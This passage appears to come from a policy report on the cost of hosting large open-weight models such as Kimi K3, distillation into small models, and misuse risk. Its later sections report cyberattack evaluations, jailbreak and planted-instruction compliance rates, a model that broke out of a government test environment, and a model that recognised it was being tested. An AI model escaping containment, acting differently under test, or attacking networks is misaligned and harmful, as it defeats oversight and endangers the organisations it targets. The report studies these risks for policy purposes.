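Going from one simultaneous request to 16 cuts the amount read per token by a factor of 4.6, much less than 16. At 256 requests or more, nearly every expert is in use, so quadrupling the requests cuts the amount read per token almost fourfold. This amount keeps falling until the chips reach their arithmetic limit or run out of memory for conversations. A very sparse model like Kimi K3 therefore needs many simultaneous requests to be cheap to run.

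Measurements fit this pattern reasonably well. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight GB300s. Umans AI got 552 tokens a second from eight B300s with 16 requests at once, about five times as many. The two tests used different software and prompts, so the close match with 4.6 is partly luck.

Each user gets slower service on a busy system. When Lambda, a cloud company, sent 32 requests at a time to 16 B200s, each user received about nine tokens a second. The first token took nine seconds on average, and 80 seconds or more for the slowest 1 per cent of requests.

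A host can speed up a single conversation with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in one step. This raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second in vLLM's test on 16 chips. On a busy system the technique can reduce total output, because checking wrong predictions takes time away from other users. Umans AI found a 27 per cent drop with eight agents running on 16 B200s. LMSYS reduces the waste by checking only the predictions likely to be right.

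Ordinary software improvements also increase speed. LMSYS raised the single-user speed from 44 to 113 tokens a second without a draft model, mostly by combining small operations and reducing the time chips spend exchanging results. Hosts can expect costs to fall for some time after a new model comes out, even on the same hardware.

### How hosts divide a model among chips

A host can split a model in several ways and often combines them:

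- **Tensor parallelism** cuts each weight matrix into slices and gives every chip one slice. All the chips work on every token and combine their results several times per layer. This gives a single user a fast answer, but the chips spend a lot of time communicating.
- **Expert parallelism** puts whole experts on different chips. The system sends each token to the chips that hold its 16 experts and then collects the results.
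- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. One chip can work on a new piece of text while the next chip continues with the previous piece.

Moonshot advises using 64 chips or more mainly because of expert parallelism. Each layer has 896 experts, so each chip holds 112 of them in an eight-chip system but only 14 in a 64-chip system. Those 14 receive tokens from all the system's users. Each chip therefore reads fewer weights per step and uses each weight for more tokens.

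Spreading the experts across more chips also frees memory on each chip. If each of 64 chips stores 14 experts per layer and a full copy of everything else, the weights take up about 137 GB of each chip's 288 GB. That leaves 151 GB for conversations, compared with about 93 GB per chip in an eight-chip system. With eight times as many chips, the larger system therefore has about 13 times as much memory for conversations.

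The arrangement depends on fast connections, because tokens travel between chips in all 92 expert layers. Kimi K3 reduces the traffic by halving each token's list of numbers, from 7,168 to 3,584, before it goes to the routed experts. The work must also be spread evenly, because the other chips have to wait for the one with the most heavily used experts. Moonshot trained the router to use all experts about equally, and vLLM can move experts between chips to balance the work further.

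Some hosts also use separate chips for reading prompts and for writing answers. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so reading is limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic, while writing is limited by memory speed. Umans AI gave each job its own server of eight B300s. With 64 requests at once, the two servers together produced 1,163 tokens a second, and each user received at least 32 a second while the model was writing. The company chose this arrangement for its paying customers.

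### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of running a model follows from two numbers:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost / tokens per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a cluster costs $40 an hour. At 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $222 per million. At 10,000 tokens a second, the same cluster running the same model produces 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $1.11 per million.

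The next table applies the formula to measured speeds for Kimi K3, assuming that a B300 or GB300 costs $5 an hour. At that price, the cluster of eight described above costs $40 an hour. Umans AI says B300s rent for about 1.4 times as much as B200s, so the table uses $3.57 an hour for a B200.

| Hardware and load | Output tokens per second | Assumed cost per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
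|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300s, one user (vLLM) | 111 | $40 | $100 |
| 8 B300s, 16 requests (Umans AI) | 552 | $40 | $20 |
| 8 B300s, highest output (Umans AI) | 907 | $40 | $12 |
| 16 B300s, 64 requests (Umans AI) | 1,163 | $80 | $19 |
| 16 B200s, 32 requests (Lambda) | 298 | $57 | $53 |

These figures are the whole hardware cost divided by the number of output tokens, although the chips also spent time processing prompts. Moonshot sells Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each request in Umans AI's tests had 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so a host charging Moonshot's prices would earn about $40 per million output tokens, including the charge for the accompanying input. In the test with 16 requests, the hardware cost half that much. If the chips were idle half the time, the cost per token would double and the host would make no profit.

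Running the model on older chips loses money at these prices. Lambda's test used four input tokens for each output token, a mix that would earn $27 per million output tokens but cost $53. At a load of 16 requests, Umans AI measured three times as much output per chip from B300s as from B200s for 1.4 times the rent, so the chips that are cheapest to rent may cost more per token when running a large model.

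Hyperstack's 32 H100s rented for $64 an hour in July 2026, or $2 per chip. To get the cost down to $15 per million output tokens, they would have to produce about 1,190 tokens a second. That is nearly three times the highest rate Umans AI got from 16 of the newer B200s.

Reported speeds for the largest systems are much higher, but they usually include input tokens. LMSYS measured 2,633 input and output tokens a second per GB300, which would cost about $0.53 per million tokens at $5 per chip-hour. Lambda's B200s processed 1,492 tokens a second in total, which comes to $10.64 per million. The tests used different prompts, but a twentyfold difference is far too large for that to be the main reason. Comparing an output-only figure with a combined one would exaggerate the gap even more, so the first thing to check in any claim about cheap tokens is whether it counts input tokens.

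Input tokens can also cost much less than the $3 list price. A coding agent sends nearly the same text again at every step, and a host can save the results of processing that text and reuse them. Umans AI found that a prompt of just over a million tokens took 151 seconds to produce its first output token, while a follow-up in the same session took two seconds. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and says that over 90 per cent of input in coding work qualifies. If exactly 90 per cent qualifies, input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens.

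### Competition among hosts

Hosts can start selling access to an open-weight model almost as soon as its developer publishes it. Umans AI had no agreement with Moonshot and no early access, but it was running Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out and offered it to all its customers within a week. LMSYS thanks seven other companies, including Google Cloud and DigitalOcean, for using its software to serve the model.

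This hadn't led to a price war over Kimi K3 by August. Umans AI charged the same prices as Moonshot, $15 for output and $0.30 for reused input. Based on the cost estimates above, a small host couldn't charge much less unless it kept its chips in heavy use. The licence may also matter because, according to Lambda, it includes a clause on selling the model as a service.

Price competition is stronger for smaller models. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, a smaller version of V4 Pro, and the cheapest third-party host charges $0.18, or 36 per cent less. Both offer the same weights, so a customer has little reason to pay more unless the service is faster or more reliable. A low price can also mean that the host has quantised the model further, which customers may notice only when the answers get worse.

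The choice of model can affect the bill more than the choice of host. AISI spent $1.19 on a 100-million-token hacking test with V4 Pro. At Moonshot's prices, the same test would cost at least $30 with Kimi K3, even if all the tokens were reused input.

A third-party host pays for chips, electricity and staff, but it doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model. When several hosts have enough traffic to keep their chips busy, competition can push the price close to the cost of running the model. The developer then has to match that price, offer a better service or recover its training costs another way.

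## Small and distilled models on one server or one chip

Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the newest AI chips, but many users can manage with a far smaller model. Small models get part of their ability from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The student can then do some of the same work on much less hardware.

### How a small model learns from a large one

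The most direct way to distil a model is to make the student's probabilities for the next token match the teacher's. At each position in a training text, the loss is

L = Σ p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v after the same preceding text, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The loss is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over a very large number of positions.

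The teacher's text shows only which token it picked, while its probabilities also show that, in this example, the second token was twice as likely as the third.

A student trained only on other models' text gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores each token. The loss usually swaps p_T and p_S, which penalises the student most for writing tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

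The other main method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written reasoning. As in output distillation from closed labs, the developer gives the teacher problems, throws out the bad responses and trains the student to predict the rest.

That method needs only text. Matching the teacher's probabilities is harder from outside because it normally requires access to the teacher's full probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can get its full probabilities, so publishing a flagship's weights gives other developers a better teacher than a paid API would.

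### From DeepSeek-R1 to Inkling-Small

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2025 with six distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on all 800,000. It used no reinforcement learning on the distilled models.

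DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The distilled model of the same size, which learned from R1's examples instead, solved 72.6 per cent, close to R1's own 79.8.

Later small models needed fewer parameters for the same score. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 41 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use, compared with 26 for an ordinary Qwen model of that size. In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 42.

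Other developers could also use R1's output to train their own models. Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions had fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model to produce s1-32B. When they replaced those examples with R1's reasoning, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 59.6 to 63.6 per cent. The new version came out about three weeks after R1 and built on two open-weight releases, Qwen for the starting model and R1 for the reasoning it was trained on.

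By 2026, developers were combining distillation with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by Mira Murati, published its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling on 15 July (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Inkling-Small followed 15 days later, with 276 billion total and 12 billion active parameters. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company trained an early version partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling, then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling-Small outscored Inkling on coding and reasoning tests. The company had also improved its pretraining data, so distillation doesn't explain all of the gain.

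### Scores at each hardware level

Mozilla's September report lists the best open-weight score for each level of hardware, using version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports scores of 52.6 on one server and 40 on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip). These are about 10 and 23 points below the top score, which works out to about 63.

Both losses may be smaller than that. Kimi K3 can run on a single server with eight B300s, and on the same date it was only three points behind the best closed model. Someone with only a few users can therefore run a near-frontier model on one very expensive server.

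The single-GPU figure of 40 looks out of date. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that score for Inkling-Small, one point less than Inkling. But Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a score of 52, also on version 4.1.1 of the index, to Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August. That would put the best single-GPU model about 11 points below the top, not 23. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that two far larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were only one point ahead.

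| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Hardware | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Not compared | One server with eight chips | 53 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | One B300 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | One gaming card | 52 |

Inkling-Small and Qwen3.8 27B both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify them and use them commercially. Inkling-Small does little arithmetic per token, but its 4-bit version needs at least 180 GB of memory, so it has to run on a data-centre chip. Qwen3.8 27B uses all its weights for every token but takes up only about 17 GB at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The model therefore fits on gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090.

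Qwen3.8 27B looks much weaker on a newer version of the index, where Tom's Hardware later reported a score of only 20, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Kimi K3 lost far fewer points when the index changed in September. Unless the two Qwen scores come from different reasoning settings, the newer tests are much harder for small models than the old ones were, and the 11-point gap from the summer badly understates how far behind a model that runs on a gaming card is.

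A coding test by the Belgian research centre imec also found that the smallest models performed much worse. In July, its *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* compared models on 64 fairly long software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The last column divides the cost of running all 64 tasks by the number solved, using rental prices for the open-weight models and the API price for Claude.

| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
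|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One H200 | 37.1% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | $0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | 63.3% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API | 62.5% | $2.45 |

In this test, four chips did only slightly better than one, by about three tasks out of 64. On eight newer chips, the open-weight result matched Claude's. But the single-chip model is very cheap for the tasks it can do, and users who can check the results automatically could afford many attempts. Alibaba has since replaced that model with Qwen3.8, so using only one chip probably reduces performance less now.

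### What survives compression

The two Inkling models allow a fairly direct comparison between a teacher and its student. The table combines results from *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small* (2026), The Decoder and Thinking Machines Lab.

| Test | What it asks for | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 77.6% | 80.2% |
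| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through a command line | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 87% | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| τ³-Banking | Acting as an agent for a simulated bank | 23.7% | 15.5% |

Coding and reasoning performance held up well, helped by the extra reinforcement learning. The banking score fell by about a third. Thinking Machines Lab also says that Inkling still does better on knowledge and factual accuracy.

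A likely reason is that a model can use one method for solving equations on thousands of problems, while every obscure fact takes up its own space in the weights. Answers in mathematics and code are also easy to check, which gives the developer plenty of clean training examples. A host can make up for some missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, that falls to 13 per cent. A loss of accuracy that barely shows on a short test can therefore make a model much less likely to complete a long task, unless it detects and corrects its mistakes.

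The Decoder describes Inkling-Small as weaker than Inkling on agent tasks generally, but it beat Inkling by 31 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes Inkling-Small's successor, a November model with 594 billion total parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi K3. When each model had ten hours to make programs run faster on AI chips, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of the 69 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 55.75. Inkling 2 Small scored higher than K3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (72.1 per cent to 68.5), but lower on scientific work in a terminal (5.7 to 8.1).

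Those are the developer's own results, and the model is small only by comparison. At 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights occupy about 316 GB, too much for one B300. It scored 31 on the Intelligence Index in use in November, well below the 44 that K3 had received in September. So within about three months, hardware a fraction of the size could run a model that matched K3's coding ability, but probably not its general ability.

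Small models can also take a lot longer to answer. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 160 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 43 million for open-weight models of similar size. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running it on a laptop and a small desktop AI computer. At the default setting, one drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes, and the model wrote about seven tokens of reasoning for each token of the drawing. Lower settings are faster but may reduce the ability that produced the high score.

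### How long the frontier takes to reach one chip

Epoch AI measured this delay for gaming cards using data up to August 2025. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, assuming 4-bit weights. It fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind, and calculated the average time between the two lines.

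| Measure | Average lag to one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the index of the time in December 2024. A Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later, in late July 2025, but was still four percentage points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so small models may take longer to catch up in ordinary use.

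Flagship open-weight models have a shorter lag behind the frontier, averaging three to four months in Epoch's later analysis. Fitting a model on one gaming card therefore added roughly three to nine months to the lag, though the two analyses used different tests.

The figures for Qwen3.8 27B allow a rough update to Epoch's estimate that models running on one gaming card lag by 6.3 months. In June 2026, yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months before it. Qwen3.8 27B came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and scored one point lower. On that index, the lag was therefore a little over five months, slightly shorter than Epoch's estimate. The newer index would almost certainly show a longer lag.

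A model that fits on a graphics card may still be too slow for real work. Tom's Hardware found that an RTX 5090 had room for Qwen3.8 27B and its full 262,000-token context. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, took about 30 minutes to produce the first token at long context lengths. The reviewers suspected a software fault. If they are right, a fix could greatly shorten the delay without new hardware or a new model.

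### How long a flagship's size slows its spread

Developers often publish a small model with the large one or soon after. DeepSeek released R1 and its distilled versions together, and Inkling-Small came 15 days after Inkling. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B came out 11 days after Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. These intervals don't show how long distillation takes, because a developer can start on the small model well before it publishes the large one's weights, which outside developers have to wait for.

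But it doesn't need to run the teacher for long. Suppose someone wants 800,000 examples from Kimi K3, as many as DeepSeek used, averaging 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. At the highest output that Umans AI measured on eight B300s, one server would take about 82 days and cost roughly $78,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. Ten servers would finish in just over a week for the same money. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the examples once would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need some 850 hours for this, which would cost about $1,700 at $2 an hour.

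A real project would also have to pay for staff, failed experiments and probably reinforcement learning. Even so, it would have to pay for hosting a flagship model only while that model, as the teacher, writes the examples, and everyone who later runs the student avoids that cost.

The hardware a threat requires therefore affects how much time a release delay gains. In the earlier example of a 90-day delay and a 64-day lag, the last 26 days gain nothing against people who can run the flagship. But all 90 days count against someone with only a gaming card, and a further two months or more may pass before a small model catches up. This extra time is probably longest for abilities that depend on wide knowledge or many steps, and shortest for abilities that developers can train using problems a computer can check.

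Conditions on open-weight releases would do the most good if they applied before a flagship model's weights were published. Thinking Machines Lab first offered Inkling 2 Small through its own service and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside experts had finished testing its safety. A developer that found a dangerous ability in a flagship during such testing could still remove the ability or withhold the weights. After publication, other developers could use the flagship to teach that ability to smaller models.

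## What hosting costs limit and what they do not

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so cost keeps most people from running it on their own hardware and nearly everyone from running thousands of copies. Publishing its weights can still matter, because some of the harms that worry governments require only one copy running for a few hours or days.

### Five kinds of user

The table uses the same assumed rent as before, $5 an hour for a B300 chip. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the two should need the same hardware.

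| User | Strongest open-weight model it can run | Hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one GPU | Qwen3.8 27B | One gaming card | $2,000 (launch price of an RTX 5090), plus electricity |
| Small group | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s for a week | $6,720 |
| Company | Kimi K3.1 Pro, or its own version of it | Eight B300s for a year | $350,000 |
| Commercial host | Kimi K3.1 Pro | A rack of 72 chips for a year | $3.2 million |
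| State or rival lab | Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a stronger model built on it | 2,400 chips for a year | $105 million |

A person with a gaming card can run the Qwen model as a private assistant that writes decent code and costs very little to leave running. It would probably be a poor tool for a long cyberattack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters, reached only step 11 on average in AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network.

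The small group can do much more. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. At the highest output Umans AI measured, and with the same mix of input and output, one server would process about 5 billion tokens in a week. That is enough for 50 attempts at about $134 each, and about five would succeed if the success rate stayed at one in ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, however, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

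The simulated network was also an easy target. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it was deliberately built with a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

A company can afford to run the model all year and adapt it to its own work. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told congressional investigators that open-weight models gave it more flexibility than closed ones. Most companies want the model for ordinary software and customer service, and with the weights they can do that work without sending data to anyone else.

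A commercial host sells access to Kimi K3 to people who lack the hardware to run it. At the speed LMSYS measured on its larger system, a 72-chip rack would process about 16 billion tokens a day, so a host's customers far outnumber the people who can run the model themselves.

A state can afford uses that the others cannot. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people, or a trillion tokens a day in all. At LMSYS's speed, Kimi K3 would need about 4,400 chips, which would cost about $530,000 a day. A smaller model might do the job for much less.

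In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said his main concern was repression and military dominance by authoritarian governments, and that it was irrelevant whether their models had open weights. He is probably right about China, where developers can hand a model to the state directly. A government with chips but no leading AI developer gains far more from a model it can download for free.

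### The cost of 30,000 agents

Hosting costs rise with the number of copies of a model, how fast they work and how long they run. Using AI to speed up AI research takes many copies working fast for a long time.

Anthropic reports 30,000 agents on its own research platform. If a unit of eight chips could serve 100 agents running on Kimi K3, the same number of agents would need 300 units, or 2,400 chips. Those chips would cost $12,000 an hour, or about $2 million a week, so the small group's $6,720 would pay for about 34 minutes.

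Serving 100 agents per unit is possible but slow. LMSYS found that eight GB300s had room for 12.2 million tokens of conversation, or about 122,000 per agent. At the highest output Umans AI measured on eight chips, each agent would write only nine tokens a second if all 100 were writing at once. For its paying customers, Umans AI chose a setup that gave 64 users at least 32 tokens a second each on 16 chips. Serving 30,000 agents that way would take 7,500 chips and cost $37,500 an hour. A real system might need fewer chips because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish.

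Either number is far beyond a hobbyist's means but within a large lab's. A well-funded start-up might be able to run the agents for a week, if a cloud company had that many chips free. It would also need chips for the experiments the agents proposed. If the model can't do a step in the research, running thousands of copies won't make up for that.

Hosting costs support a limit on AI-driven research far more than a limit on misuse. Amodei proposes that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. If an outsider publishes an equally good model during that wait, other outsiders can use it immediately, but only those with thousands of chips can get much research out of it. Few companies have that many, and governments can see many of their purchases and rentals. For example, the American licensing rule for Chinese companies' overseas computing starts at roughly 750 H100s,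 which provide much less computing power than 2,400 B300s.

### Harms that need only one copy

In December, AISI published results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

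These are closed models, and AISI had turned off their safeguards. But renting eight B300s for 15.4 hours would cost only $616, so a small group could afford to do the same with an open-weight model of Kimi K3's size once one is capable enough. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, that could happen around the middle of 2027.

Real networks may be harder to attack than Zero Energy, which had no security staff watching it and lacked recent software patches. A mistake in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he called it a significant step up.

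Someone who can't afford a server can buy access from a third-party host. The host can screen requests and ban customers, just as a closed lab can. But a customer banned by one host can go to another that offers the same weights, whereas only Anthropic and the companies it authorises can sell Claude. A host's filters can also make an open-weight model look safer than it is. Anzen Research warns that some refusal figures in its audit of Kimi K3 reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

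Fine-tuning a flagship model takes more memory and skill than running it, so it requires a group with some money. But the group has to do it only once, because if it publishes a version with weaker safeguards, everyone else can download that version for free. Users also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

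Published weights also remain available as hardware gets cheaper. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB and an RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so even if the memory on such cards doubled every two years, the model wouldn't fit on one for about 11 years. Rental prices could fall much sooner. If B300s dropped to the $2 an hour each that H100s cost in July 2026, renting eight for a week would cost $2,688. People with less money will probably get similar abilities from smaller models before then.

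### Why nobody can undo a release

AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, screen requests, ban customers or withdraw the model.

Before release, the developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. If researchers later find a way around a safeguard, the developer can publish a better version of the model but can't make anyone switch to it.

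Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July open letter against premature restrictions, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The letter had more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation before it can sue. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited this. A licence is most likely to restrain companies with something to lose, and the users who cause concern are rarely companies of that kind.

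Even governments have trouble seeing who uses the models. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Uren reports that 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August. That figure excludes people who run models on private hardware.

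Victims and security firms may therefore discover an attack before the developer does. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). DeepSeek also sells access through its own service, so the hackers may not have run the weights themselves.

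The loss of control matters even when nobody intends harm. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, according to the American firm Frontier Security. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have been involved in similar incidents. Ding and Anderson add that Kimi K3, unlike some of the American models, didn't then attack other companies' websites. A closed lab can respond to such an incident by changing the model for all its users at once, whereas every host of an open-weight model has to contain its own agents.

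### What official tests have found

The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

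On the simulated corporate network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The difference is larger than it looks because the later steps take more work and specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. The most capable closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

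For these capability tests, the institutes used American models with their outer safeguards, such as request filters, turned off, though the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any exploits or attacks. Someone a closed lab would turn away therefore gains from Kimi K3 even though stronger models exist, because that person's best alternative was GLM-5.2 or something like it.

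Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found a clear improvement. The security firm ran the weights on its own system, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a task in the firm's suite of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest suite, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

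Whether a model refuses depends a lot on how someone asks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards). It refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

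SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a similar result when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Resistance to jailbreaks has improved since September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. GLM-5.2 did much better on both kinds of test, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

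That improvement protects people who use the model through a well-run service but does little against someone who has the weights and is willing to alter them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

The setup can also change the results. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3's misaligned behaviour and persuasion varied several-fold between two configurations. The model also nearly always recognised that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. This is one small audit, but its logs are public, so others can check it.

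### Attempts to publish safer weights

Since a developer can't control a model after release, its main chance to make the model safer comes during training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without these measures.

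The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the filtering could not have removed what the older model had already learned. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. A developer could meet that aim and still publish weights as good at hacking as the best closed model, including abilities that closed labs offer only to approved customers.

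Moonshot announced the scores in October and published the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that nobody outside the company could check the scores until the weights were out. By then the release was irreversible. Giving independent testers private access before release would solve this.

Other Chinese developers have taken different precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Of these measures, only withholding the weights lets the developer respond to misuse later.

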